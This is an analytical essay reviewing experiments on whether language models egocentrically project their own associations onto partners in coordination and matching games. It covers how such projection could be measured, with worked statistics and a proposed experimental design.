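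| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual or group term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket commercial | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic fine | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space programme | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 8.9 |

Each model showed a statistically significant gap in three of the four stories, though LLaMA 2's gap for the supermarket was only one point. Choi and colleagues give the students' gap for the space programme as 17.2, but this is the average for all four stories in the 1977 paper. The correct figure is 8.9, and the gaps for GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 were at least twice that.

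A serious weakness of the study is that the models did not make the choices themselves. When Choi and colleagues let them choose, a model usually gave the same answer for all 40 characters, so there was no second group to compare. The researchers instead inserted each option into the conversation as though the model had chosen it. This measures how an answer already in the conversation affects the next estimate, but it can't show whether a model projects what stands out to it, because in many of these cases the model would have chosen the other option.

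Choi and colleagues also tested free choices in the four cases where a model had chosen both options. GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 had gaps of about 20 points on the space programme. The gaps for Mixtral on the term paper and Claude 3 on the traffic fine were 1 point or less and not significant. The researchers thought these results confirmed their main result, but the evidence is mixed at best.

Dawes's argument also makes the study's results harder to interpret. On the space programme, GPT-4 estimated that 60% of its peers would agree with it, whichever option it had supposedly chosen. This is less than the 67% a person with no other information should expect, and by the formula above it would be correct if *s* were 0.6. We can't tell from the study whether 60% is too high. GPT-4's estimate also apparently didn't vary between characters, so the 40 characters are hardly 40 independent observations.

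The estimates also depended heavily on other text in the conversation. In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues added a paragraph after the model's supposed choice. When the paragraph argued for the opposite option, Claude 3's gap on the supermarket story went from 25.5 points to −29.5, so its estimates favoured the option it had not "chosen". When the paragraph described unicorns at an ice cream party, LLaMA 2's gap on the same story rose from 1 point to 37. A stable belief that others are like oneself would not produce these shifts. Reasoning step by step before answering cut GPT-4's gap on the space programme from 20 points to 0.3, but asking it to reconsider its reasoning raised its gap on the supermarket story from 8.3 to 24.5.

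No direct replication with newer models seems to have appeared, but *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) addresses a similar question. It compared how models divide a payoff between themselves and someone else when they choose as a participant and when they predict what a participant would prefer. Most models' answers changed little. The exception was GPT-5.4, which chose selfishly but predicted that others would be generous, at least when the options came in the standard order, so it did not simply attribute its own choice to other people. The other models may be projecting, or they may answer both questions from the same general picture of how people behave. Experiments that vary only what a model privately knows can better separate these explanations.

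## How can an experiment tell egocentric error from bad luck?

A failed match is weak evidence of egocentric projection, because even the best choice often misses. But we can work out how much of a player's miss rate was caused by its choice.

Suppose 60% of partners choose 2000, 20% choose 1981, 10% choose 1979, and 5% each choose 1978 and 1980. A player who always chooses 1979 misses 90% of the time. But the best available choice, 2000, still misses 40% of the time, because the partners disagree among themselves. So 40 of the 90 points were unavoidable, and the other 50 came from the choice. If *q_max* is the share of partners who choose the most popular option and *q_c* is the share who choose the player's option, then

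miss rate = (1 − *q_max*) + (*q_max* − *q_c*),

where the first bracket is the unavoidable part and the second is the cost of the choice.

| Player | Miss rate | Unavoidable | Due to the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses 2000 | 40% | 40 | 0 |
| Chooses each year as often as the partners do | 58.5% | 40 | 18.5 |
| Chooses at random | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| Always chooses 1979 | 90% | 40 | 50 |

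A player who always chooses 1979 misses only 2.25 times as often as one who always chooses 2000. If we start out thinking the two equally likely and see only that the player missed, we should be 69% sure that the player is the one who chooses 1979. Ten misses in a row would raise the odds to more than 3,000 to 1.

Usually, though, we can see what the player chose, and then it matters much less whether the choice matched. We need to know how partners of that kind choose, which takes a fairly large sample. The Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments had about 50 participants each. If 60% of 50 people choose 2000, the true share could be 14 points higher or lower.

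### Why a bad choice isn't yet projection

Several other things could lead a model to choose 1979 and lose 50 points. Models usually sample their answers at random, so a single 1979 may be a rare draw. The model may have a wrong stereotype of its partner, for instance that people in Nottingham love number puzzles, without 1979 standing out to the model itself. It may also have misread the task and chosen freely.

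A model may also have chosen 1979 just because it came first in the list. Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, often wrote elaborate rationales and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Models often explained choosing the first option by saying another model would probably do the same.

All of these produce the same losing choice, so an experiment has to change something that affects only one of them.

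### Asking for a pick, a guess and a match

If a model picks 1979 when choosing freely, predicts that its partner will choose 1979, and chooses 1979 when trying to match, its answers fit projection. Noise would not keep producing the same year over many runs, and a wrong stereotype would often lead the model to pick one year and predict another. But a model would also give the same answer to all three questions if it ignored the instructions or always took the first option.

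The comparison works only if the prompts differ in nothing else, which is hard to achieve. In their guess task, Aharon and colleagues told the model to guess what another language model would choose, but not whether that other model was choosing freely or trying to match. A model might reasonably guess differently in the two cases.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked models and people open questions such as "name any city in the world". They told the models to think thoroughly when trying to match, but not when picking freely. When they later added that one-sentence instruction to the picking task, two copies of a model gave the same answer 45% of the time, down from 57%. The original difference in instructions had therefore hidden part of the effect of trying to match.

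### Asking how likely a match is

We can also ask the model how likely its partner is to have made the same choice. A model that was only guessing when it chose 1979 should give a low probability. If its estimate is 70% and only 10% of partners choose 1979, it has overestimated by 60 percentage points.

One answer can't show whether a model is calibrated. Over many questions, a calibrated model's answers should match at about the rate it predicts, such as 70% of the time when it predicts a 70% chance of a match. We should ask for the prediction in a separate run because Choi and colleagues found that an answer already in the conversation can change the next estimate.

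However, a model's stated probabilities may carry little information. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model read negotiations and infer what mattered most to one of the parties. Its stated confidence averaged 0.537 when it was right and 0.520 when it was wrong. A model that answers "about 50%" to every question will look overconfident after choosing 1979 and underconfident after choosing 2000, without projecting in either case. So it's worth first checking whether the model's stated probabilities rise with the real ones.

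Asking for a concrete prediction may work better than asking for a probability. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a word game in which one player gives hints about secret keywords and an opponent who hasn't seen the keywords tries to intercept the code. If the hint-giver predicts that the opponent will succeed on nearly every turn, it is acting as though the opponent knew the keywords.

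None of this distinguishes projection from a wrong stereotype, because a model that wrongly believes its partner is a number theorist will be just as overconfident about 1979.

### Shuffling the list for each player

If two players see the options in the same order and both take the first, they always match, which looks like coordination. If each player sees five options in a separate random order, the same habit produces a match only one time in five.

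A few shared orders aren't enough. Aharon and colleagues ran each question 30 times under each of three random orders. Consider a model that always takes the first option. Any two runs with the same order agree, and two runs with different orders agree one time in five. With five options, the expected coordination index over all 90 runs is

(3 × 30 × 29) / (90 × 89) + (1 − 0.326) × 1/5 ≈ 0.326 + 0.135 ≈ 0.46,

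which gives an NCI of about 2.3. People in Nottingham averaged 2.18 when they were trying to match. So a model could appear to coordinate better than people by paying attention only to position. This doesn't mean that position explains the models' scores, but three orders can't rule it out. With a new order for every run, the expected NCI falls back to 1.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rotated the action labels in its games and converted the answers back before scoring. It also reported how much each game's score varied across rotations, which directly measures the bias from labeling. The two players need different rotations so that a habit of taking the first option doesn't produce matches.

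We should also tell the players that they see the options in different orders. Until a model knows this, picking the first option is a sensible guess. If it still picks the first option after being told, it is treating its own order as shared, which is a simple form of egocentric projection.

The experiment should change only meaningless features. Replacing 1979 with another year would create a different game, and even small changes in wording can affect how models play. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) renamed a signal from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light", and several models played differently even though the payoffs stayed the same.

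### Changing the partner

A model that chose 1979 because of a stereotype about people in Nottingham should reconsider if its partner is from somewhere else. If it chose 1979 because the year stands out to it, it may give the same answer whoever the partner is.

It's more informative to tell the model how such partners choose, for example that 60 of the last 100 chose 2000 and 10 chose 1979. That should correct any stereotype the model has of them. A model that still expects 1979 is giving its own association more weight than 100 observations, which is unreasonable even if its association is some evidence of what others will choose.

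Such a test can easily change too much, as Aharon and colleagues' "culture" prompt did. For the Nottingham questions, the prompt replaced the partner, another language model, with a person from Nottingham. It also told the model being tested that it was from Nottingham and should base its decision on what people there would like. Coordination improved, but we can't tell which change was responsible.

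Ballestero and colleagues changed only the partner, telling models that they faced either an identical copy or another person. The rate at which copies agreed changed by two points or less. To tell whether the models ignored the partner, we have to compare the answers themselves, because the agreement rate doesn't depend on which answer is popular. A model could choose Paris for a copy and London for a person, and agree with itself equally often in both cases.

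An irrelevant description is a useful control. When Li and colleagues described a negotiator as senior or junior, the reader identified that person's top priority equally well. If a model's answers change with any description, we learn little from a change in response to a relevant one.

### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play pairs a model with a copy of itself, and cross-play pairs it with a partner produced independently. In Ballestero and colleagues' matching task, copies agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with 52% across all pairs of models.

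Successful self-play rules out pure noise, because a model that chose at random among five years would match its copy only 20% of the time. But a gap between self-play and cross-play doesn't by itself show that anyone reasoned badly. Let *p_j* and *q_j* be the probabilities with which two players choose option *j*. They match each other with probability Σ *p_j* *q_j*, and their copies match with probabilities Σ *p_j*² and Σ *q_j*². Then

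½(Σ *p_j*² + Σ *q_j*²) − Σ *p_j* *q_j* = ½ Σ (*p_j* − *q_j*)².

The right-hand side can never be negative, so two players can't match each other more often than they match, on average, their own copies. The gap between these two rates measures how differently the players choose.

For example, a model that chooses 1979 nine times in ten and 2000 otherwise matches its copy 82% of the time, but matches the partners described at the start only 15% of the time. The gap shows that the model's choice depends on something those partners don't share. It doesn't show whether the model predicted that they would share it.

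In one of their signalling games, Hayler and colleagues found that models often chose a signal that their partner could read in either of two ways. They say these failures don't show whether the models reasoned badly about their partner's beliefs or didn't notice that there was no shared convention.

### Asking the model to avoid a match

If the player instead wins only when the choices differ, a model that expects its partner to choose 1979 should avoid that year. Choosing 2000 would match 60% of the partners described above, while choosing 1978 would match only 5%. A model that always takes the first option, or that never understood the task, has no reason to change its answer between the two games. A switch from 1979 when matching to 2000 when avoiding is good evidence that the model attributed 1979 to its partner, although a wrong stereotype could also explain the switch.

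The test is cleanest when the partner is still trying to match and the model knows this. If both are trying to avoid each other, the partner's choices change too, and we no longer know which options are likely to avoid a match.

In Ballestero and colleagues' version, both players tried to avoid giving the same answer. Copies of a model gave the same answer 27% of the time, different models 8%, and people 4%. Copies agreed only 12% of the time when the researchers asked them to list up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random, so the models did have other answers available.

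Sinishaw and colleagues found the same difficulty in games with explicit payoffs. Several small open-weight models did well when copies of the same model had to choose the same action, but came close to the worst possible result when the copies had to choose different ones. So copies may match because they are alike, without reasoning about each other.

### A private cue chosen at random

The most direct test gives the model a private association and checks whether the model attributes it to its partner.

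Before showing the five years, the experimenter gives the model a short note about a ship. In version A the ship sailed in 1979, and in version B it sailed in 1981. The experimenter truthfully tells the model that a computer chose the version at random and that the partner hasn't seen any note. The model then predicts which year the partner will choose.

Say the model predicts 1979 in 55 of 100 runs with note A and in 20 of 100 runs with note B. The projection effect is

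55/100 − 20/100 = 0.35.

Its standard error is

√(0.55 × 0.45/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) ≈ 0.064,

so the 95% interval is 0.35 ± 1.96 × 0.064, or about 0.22 to 0.48.

A sound reasoner would show an effect of zero, because the partner never saw the note and is equally likely to choose 1979 whichever version the model read. A sound reasoner could still misjudge that likelihood badly, as could a model with a wrong stereotype, but the error would be the same with both notes. Noise wouldn't favour 1979 more under one note than the other, and neither would a habit of taking the first option, provided that each run lists the options in a new random order.

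This is also why a random note makes a better test for egocentric error than the model's own spontaneous choice. By Dawes's argument, the model may be right to treat its own choice as evidence about its partner, but it has no such reason to rely on a note that a computer chose at random.

Misreading is harder to exclude. If the model overlooked the statement that the partner hadn't seen the note, its prediction could be reasonable. The experimenter should ask the model in separate runs whether the partner saw the note. Zhang (2026) made a similar check in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, after models playing characters revealed things the characters couldn't know. Most models correctly said what their character could understand. But one, GLM-4.7-Flash, said in all 288 scenes that its character understood speech in a language the character didn't know, so at least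 part of its failure was misreading.

The experiment should also include a public version, in which the partner has read the same note and the model knows it. In this version, a shift towards the year in the note may be sensible. If the public notes produce an effect of 0.65 and the private ones 0.35, the model is treating private information as a little over half as relevant as shared information. If neither has any effect, the notes were probably too dull to matter, and the null result for the private ones is weak evidence about projection.

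The effect on predictions can also make matches less likely. Suppose 2000 matches 60% of the time and 1979 matches 10% of the time. If note A moves 35% of a model's choices from 2000 to 1979, the model's chance of matching falls by 0.35 × (60 − 10) = 17.5 percentage points.

A note mentioning 1979 might make the model more likely to write "1979" in any context, even if it assumes nothing about its partner. This would still count as egocentric projection, but it might need a different remedy. A more serious limitation is that the experimenter planted the association. A model might ignore stories about ships and still assume that everyone notices primes, so the experiment can't replace tests that use the model's own associations. Li and colleagues planted something closer to a motive by changing only the reader's private payoffs, while Zhang changed only a fact hidden from the character.

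### How many runs, and how many questions?

A model's answers vary, so we need many runs to estimate how often it gives each one. Hayler and colleagues, for example, prompted models 100 times from the same point in a game.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against removing the randomness by setting the temperature (which controls how random the output is) to zero, because this changes the behaviour being measured. Suppose a model is choosing between 1979 and 1981, and answers 1979 with probability 0.51 after note A and 0.49 after note B. The real effect is 0.02, but at temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so the effect appears to be 1. If the model answers without reasoning first and its developer reveals the probabilities of its possible answers, we can use those directly instead of sampling.

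Running one question many times measures the effect only for that question. Suppose we repeat the experiment with 20 questions and 100 runs per note. The effect again averages 0.35, but it varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.30. Treating all the runs as independent gives an interval of 0.35 ± 0.03. The correct calculation finds the effect for each question and treats these as 20 observations, which gives 0.35 ± 0.14, an interval about five times as wide.

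This problem is common in tests of language models. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error three times larger on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) counts several wordings of one question as a single question, so its method resamples whole questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that even the corrected methods tend to give intervals that are too narrow when there are only a handful of questions. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or more suitable classical ones, because the usual normal approximation and the bootstrap perform poorly.

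Agreement rates are calculated from pairs of answers, and these pairs are correlated because each answer appears in many of them. Fifty independent answers, for example, form 1,225 pairs. Ballestero and colleagues had planned to use an ordinary *t*-test, then realised that it would ignore these correlations and exaggerate significance, so they resampled the answers instead. For the models, they resampled within each of the 12 questions, so the resulting intervals describe those questions and not open questions in general.

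The wording of the prompt and any model that grades the answers also add uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors that ignored such choices were 53–70% too small in two applications. Matching games avoid part of this problem, because a simple program can check whether two years are the same.

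Some questions leave little room for a note to have an effect. If a model already predicts 1979 in 99% of runs without a note, adding one can raise that by at most one percentage point. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies of Gemma3-27B agreed 92% of the time when picking, 92% when trying to match and 93% when trying to avoid a match. A small pilot can identify questions on which the model's predictions vary, but the main experiment should use new runs, since some pilot results will look promising by chance.

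Tests that use the model's own associations also need questions where its favourite answer differs from the partners'. If both favour 2000, a model that projects will be right, and we can't tell it from one that reasons well.

### What reasoning traces can add

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model might write that 1979 is the obvious choice for anyone, which can look like evidence of egocentric error but may not explain why the model chose it.

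But a model can describe the right strategy without following it. Ballestero and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning in their experiment. When models were trying to match, the share of texts that discussed a suitable strategy was 68 percentage points higher than when they were picking freely, but agreement was only 14 points higher. When they were trying to avoid a match, the share was also 68 points higher than with free picking, and agreement was 31 points lower. These percentages measure different things, so we shouldn't expect equal changes. Still, the models often discussed the need for an obscure answer and then gave the same one as their copies.

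In a starker example from Zhang, GLM-4.7-Flash noted in its reasoning that two people were gossiping in a language its character didn't understand. The character then told a companion where the wallet was.

Traces are more useful as a source of hypotheses. Few people would guess from the choices alone that models preferred 1979 because it is prime. Once a trace suggests this, we can test it by replacing 1979 with 1977, which is not prime. If the preference disappears, primality was probably the reason, but if it moves to 1977, something else was.

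### A design that a reader could run

The following design uses 40 questions with five options each. For each question, choose two options, A and B, and write a short note that mentions one or the other. Recruit 400 people, tell them that they are trying to match an AI model, and give each of them a separate random order. Half see no note, and the other half see note A or note B at random. Then put each question to the model in six ways:

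| Task | Note given to the model | Has the partner seen the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick freely | None | No partner |
| Predict the partner's choice | None | No note exists |
| Match the partner and state the chance of success | None | No note exists |
| Predict the partner's choice | A or B, at random | No |
| Match the partner | A or B, at random | No |
| Predict the partner's choice | A or B, at random | Yes, the same one |

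Each question has nine prompts, counting the two notes separately. Running each prompt 20 times gives 7,200 short runs in total. Every run should be a new conversation with the options in a new order. The prompt should tell the model what its partner is trying to do and that the partner sees the options in a different order. In a few hundred extra runs, the experimenter should ask the model only whether its partner has seen the note.

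Experimenters should choose the main measure and the smallest effect that would matter before starting. Here the main measure is the average effect of the private notes on predictions, with each question counting once. If the true effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.20, and answers are about as variable as in the worked example, the 95% interval will be about ±0.08. Doubling the number of questions would narrow it to ±0.055, while doubling the runs would narrow it only to ±0.07, so extra money should go on questions.

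Another useful check is to run one prompt twice and compare the two sets of answers as if they came from different notes. The effect should be close to zero, and if it isn't, something is wrong with the experiment.

Suppose the smallest effect that matters is 0.10. An interval from 0.22 to 0.48 then shows substantial projection, as long as the model knows that the partner hasn't seen the note. An interval from −0.04 to 0.06 shows that any effect is too small to matter, as long as the public notes change the model's predictions. An interval from −0.05 to 0.20 is inconclusive, so the experiment needs more questions.

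## What do models choose when they must match an unseen partner?

Aharon and colleagues found the preference for 1979 in the largest study of language models in matching games. They gave more than 20 models a set of 28 questions from Bardsley and colleagues' experiments, 14 from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham. Each model answered every question 90 times, in three random orders.

A typical question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, each worth 10 points. In the coordinate task, the researchers told the model that its partner was "another LLM" (large language model) and that both would earn the points if they chose the same option. In the original experiments, people tried to match other people.

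The main analysis covers seven open-weight models. Three are 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and two are 72-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen, all from 2024. The other two are OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, from August 2025. The table gives the average NCI for people and for the Llama and Qwen families, with no extra advice in the prompt. Random choice scores about 1.

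| Questions and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed barely more than chance when they picked freely, but when they had to match, their NCI was 65% higher in Amsterdam and 82% higher in Nottingham. The Llama models' NCI was only 11% higher in Amsterdam and 13% higher in Nottingham, and the Qwen models' was about 8% higher in both. So the models' agreement came mostly from what they would have picked anyway.

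The comparison also favors the models, because the human scores measure agreement among 50 different people, while the model scores measure agreement among repeated runs of two or three closely related models. A model that always chose the first option would score about 2.3 in this design, and only one of the twelve model scores is higher.

When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, the models still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions, both when guessing and when matching. Aharon and colleagues write that people also did better than models from a single family on the Nottingham questions, but their reported averages show Llama ahead of people in both tasks and Qwen ahead in one.

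### Saturday night, Florida and money

The largest gaps came from three Nottingham questions. When asked about times of the week, people who had to guess or match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers. The models had the relevant knowledge, because nearly all chose Saturday night when a prompt asked them to think about Nottingham's culture.

Another question offers Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people chose Florida, even though Ontario is the odd one out as the only option outside the United States. Their NCI of 2.88 means that two people agreed 58% of the time, which requires between 70% and 76% of them to have given the same answer. Florida is the most famous holiday destination of the five, and people favored fame over uniqueness here, as students did when choosing between Lincoln, Washington and Tianjin. The models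 almost always chose whichever option came first.

The prizes question offers champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy and nothing. When people had to match, their NCI was 4.33, so about 93% of them must have chosen money. The models most often chose chocolate. Their NCI was 2.71 when they had to match and 2.8 when they just picked a prize, so trying to match didn't make them agree more often.

When the models had to guess another model's choice on this question, their NCI was only 1.89. The guess prompt's wording may be part of the reason, because it first states that the model will earn the points shown on whatever option it chooses, and only later that a wrong guess earns nothing.

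The paper doesn't give the percentage of models' answers to the five-years question that were 1979, so we can't calculate how often a model choosing 1979 would have matched another model.

Aharon and colleagues think the models did worse in Nottingham because they tend to choose options that are central in some way. To test this, they had GPT-5.2 (December 2025) classify each option as unique, central, extreme or the only one lacking some property, and then compared people's choices with those of GPT-oss-120B. In Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B chose mostly "central" options, while people's choices were more varied. But it's hard to say what would make chocolate central among those five prizes, and a tendency to pick the first option explains the Florida result better.

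### Mixing people with a model

To see how well people and models would match each other, Aharon and colleagues compared the NCI of 50 human answers with the NCI of 50 answers drawn from both people and GPT-oss-120B. In the coordinate task, including the model's answers lowered the NCI by 0.54 in Amsterdam and by 0.87 in Nottingham.

To judge how bad that is, suppose half the answers in the mixture come from people and half from the model. Two answers drawn at random are both human a quarter of the time, both from the model a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. Let *H* be the people's NCI, *M* the model's, and *X* the rate at which a person matches the model, scaled in the same way so that chance is 1. Then

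NCI of the mixture = (*H* + *M* + 2*X*) / 4.

If the model were replaced by players choosing at random, *M* and *X* would both be 1, and the NCI would change by −¾(*H* − 1). The last column of the table shows this change.

| Questions and task | People alone | Change after adding GPT-oss-120B | Change after adding random players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
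| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | −0.54 | −0.64 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | −0.68 | −0.74 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | −0.87 | −0.89 |

When people were trying to match, adding GPT-oss-120B lowered coordination almost as much as adding players who chose at random. In Nottingham the mixture's NCI was about 1.31, so *M* + 2*X* must be about 3.06. Since *M*, the model's own NCI, can't be below 1, *X* can be at most about 1.03, so a person would have matched the model about as often as chance at best. If *M* was 2, as it roughly was for Llama and Qwen, *X* would be about 0.53. With five options, that is a match about one time in ten, compared with one in five for random choice.

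People and models can coordinate much better when the same cue is clear to both players, as in another of Aharon and colleagues' games. Two players occupy different squares on a nine-by-nine board with several discs on it. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of them. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. An obvious rule is to give each disc to the nearer player.

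The researchers paired GPT-oss-120B with choices that students had made in an earlier experiment. Over ten boards, a student and the model together earned about 61 points on average, compared with 51 for two students and 66 for a student and a simple program that followed the nearest-player rule. GPT-oss-20B did worse, with about 47. This isn't a pure coordination game, because each player would rather have the discs, but it shows that a model can match people well when the board suggests an answer.

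### Were the models projecting?

Each model's partner was another LLM, and chocolate was the right answer for matching it, whatever the model's reason for choosing it. The models' NCI of 2.71 implies that between 65% and 72% of their answers were chocolate. With a partner drawn from the same seven models, chocolate would therefore match about two times in three, and money at most about one time in three. Chocolate would almost never match someone from Nottingham.

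The same could be true of 1979, if most other models choose it too. Taking the first option is also defensible, because the researchers didn't tell the models that the options were shuffled, and two runs had the same order about a third of the time.

So these results show that people and models find different things salient, but not that the models misjudged their partners. Showing that would require comparing each model's guesses with other models' choices. If the Llama models guessed that their partner would choose Llama's favourites, while most other models chose something else, they would at least have been wrong in an egocentric way. Aharon and colleagues released their data, so someone could check this without running a new experiment.

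The answer would still be hard to interpret, because "another LLM" could mean a copy of the same model. If a Llama model assumed this, it would be right to predict its own favourite. Telling the model which LLM its partner is would avoid this problem.

### Five models and 75 prompts

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a smaller test that put open-ended questions to five reasoning models released in 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The experimenter told each model that it was playing with other AI models and would earn a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. The maximum score per prompt was therefore 4 points.

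GPT-5 did best, averaging 1.84 matches per prompt. Claude and Grok averaged 1.71, DeepSeek 1.69 and Gemini 1.64. On average, a pair of models agreed on 43% of the prompts. The ranking means little, since GPT-5 beat Gemini by only 15 points out of a possible 300 and the post reports one answer from each model to each prompt.

All five models answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10 and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Four named Springfield when asked for a minor town in the USA. One commenter pointed out that Fairview and Midway are more common as town names, but Springfield is better known for being common. That makes it a good choice for someone trying to guess what others will say.

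Some of the failures look egocentric. When asked for "an AI model", Grok 4 answered "Grok", which the experimenter thought was clearly not the focal point. When asked for a random-looking string, it gave a 36-character identifier that is the worked example in the internet standard for such identifiers. That string may well stand out to a model that has read a lot of technical documentation, but it's a poor choice for matching a partner, much as 1979 is for people trying to match each other.

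Other failures had more ordinary causes. When the prompt was "A rich man", the answers included "and a poor man" and "If I were a Rich Man", and a commenter suspected that the models hadn't understood the task. The experimenter replied that the models' reasoning showed they had understood it. He or she thought models give odd answers when they can't find an obvious one. The scoring was also strict: it ignored capital letters and punctuation, but a garbled character in the name of a French wine would have prevented a match.

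### Shared bias or mutual reasoning?

Another commenter objected that the models weren't really coordinating, and that the results looked like "shared bias, not mutual reasoning". Models trained on much the same text might give the same answers even if none of them considers the others. The experiment had no human baseline and no way to distinguish shared bias from mutual reasoning.

The experimenter answered by citing part of Claude's reasoning about the prompt "An island". Claude had written that it needed an answer other models would also pick, and had called this a Schelling point, a term that didn't appear in the instructions. This shows that Claude understood the game, but not that its reasoning produced the answer. The experimenter also suggested asking the same questions without mentioning a partner, which would be a better test.

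In November 2025, Ballestero and colleagues compared free choices with attempts to match a partner, using 16 models and 301 people in the United States. When picking freely, different models agreed 36% of the time, compared with 14% for people, so the models share a strong bias. When trying to match, models agreed 52% of the time and people 31%.

The answers are more revealing than the agreement rates. The table gives the most common answer to six of the twelve questions and the percentage who gave it.

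| Question | Models picking freely | Models trying to match | People trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive number | 7 (37%) | 1 (79%) | 2 (33%) |
| City | Tokyo (45%) | Paris (53%) | New York (50%) |
| Letter | A (27%) | E (50%) | A (73%) |
| Month | January (23%) | January (51%) | November (36%) |
| Car manufacturer | Toyota (92%) | Toyota (98%) | Ford (47%) |
| Flower | Rose (71%) | Rose (95%) | Rose (84%) |

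Nearly every model names Toyota whether or not it has a partner, so shared bias alone can explain that choice. But it can't explain why, when the models had to match a partner, the number 1 rose from 6% of their answers to 79% and Tokyo fell from 45% to 8%. The extra instruction to think thoroughly may have contributed, but it gives no reason to favour 1 over 7, so the models were probably responding to the goal of matching.

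The models may not have reached this answer by considering each other, though. Many books and articles have described Schelling's number question, so a model might choose 1 because it learned from them that people choose 1.

The five models' agreement on 7 in the LessWrong test is weak evidence of anything beyond shared bias, because models often say 7 even when they have no partner to match. "Pond" is better evidence because it's an odd answer to a request for a minor lake, but there is no baseline for how often models give it without a partner.

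Trying to match doesn't always help. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 89% of the time when simply picking an answer and 79% when trying to match. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 also agreed slightly less often when trying to match. If copies already favour the same answer, thinking about what the other might choose can lead them away from it.

Mutual reasoning also doesn't rule out projection. A model can rightly try to predict what others will choose, but base that prediction on its own associations. The commenter and the experimenter were arguing about whether the models considered each other, while projection concerns whether they did so accurately.

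When trying to match, people and models gave the same most common answer to only four of the twelve questions: blue, rose, pizza and honesty. Some of the differences have explanations other than egocentric projection. People took part on 24 November, and 36% of those trying to match chose November, compared with 11% of those picking freely. They presumably chose the current month because everyone taking part would know the date. The models' prompts didn't include the date, so the models couldn't use the same cue.

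Most of these models are now more than a year old. Aharon and colleagues also ran smaller tests on Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, and GPT-5.4, from 2026. No matching-game results seem to have appeared for models from the second half of 2026, but newer models won't necessarily do better. In a signalling game, Hayler and colleagues found no reliable link between capability and coordination, even with Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol included.

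### When agents must choose differently

Being alike helps agents match but hinders them when they have to differ. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with a classic computer science problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both forks next to it to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat. When five copies of a model acted simultaneously without communicating, GPT-5.2 got stuck in 25% of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that acted at random got stuck in 13%. With 20 to 30 trials per model, GPT-5.2 may be no worse than random, but the other four clearly were.

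These failures aren't evidence of projection either, because copies can get stuck without predicting anything about each other. Telling Gemini to think about what the others would do cut how often its copies got stuck from 90% to 5%, which suggests that it had not been considering them. Three rounds of discussion before each move eliminated the problem, as did a rule about which fork to take first, but a single round of messages made almost no difference.

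Predicting the partner can also fail when the two must choose differently. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, had copies of a model predict each other's choices before choosing targets such as coloured balls. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the copies had to choose the same target, but only about 30% of the time when they had to choose different ones. Suppose each copy expects the other to take the red ball and therefore takes the blue one. Both predictions are wrong, and the copies choose the same ball. Each copy has correctly predicted the other's initial choice but hasn't accounted for the other making the same prediction.

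## Do models invent a convention and take it to be the natural one?

In a matching game, the options have labels, and one of them may at least stand out to everybody. In a signalling game, one player sends a signal and the other must interpret it. If they have agreed on nothing beforehand, they need a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only if both players follow it. The sender may choose a meaning that seems obvious and expect the receiver to find it obvious too.

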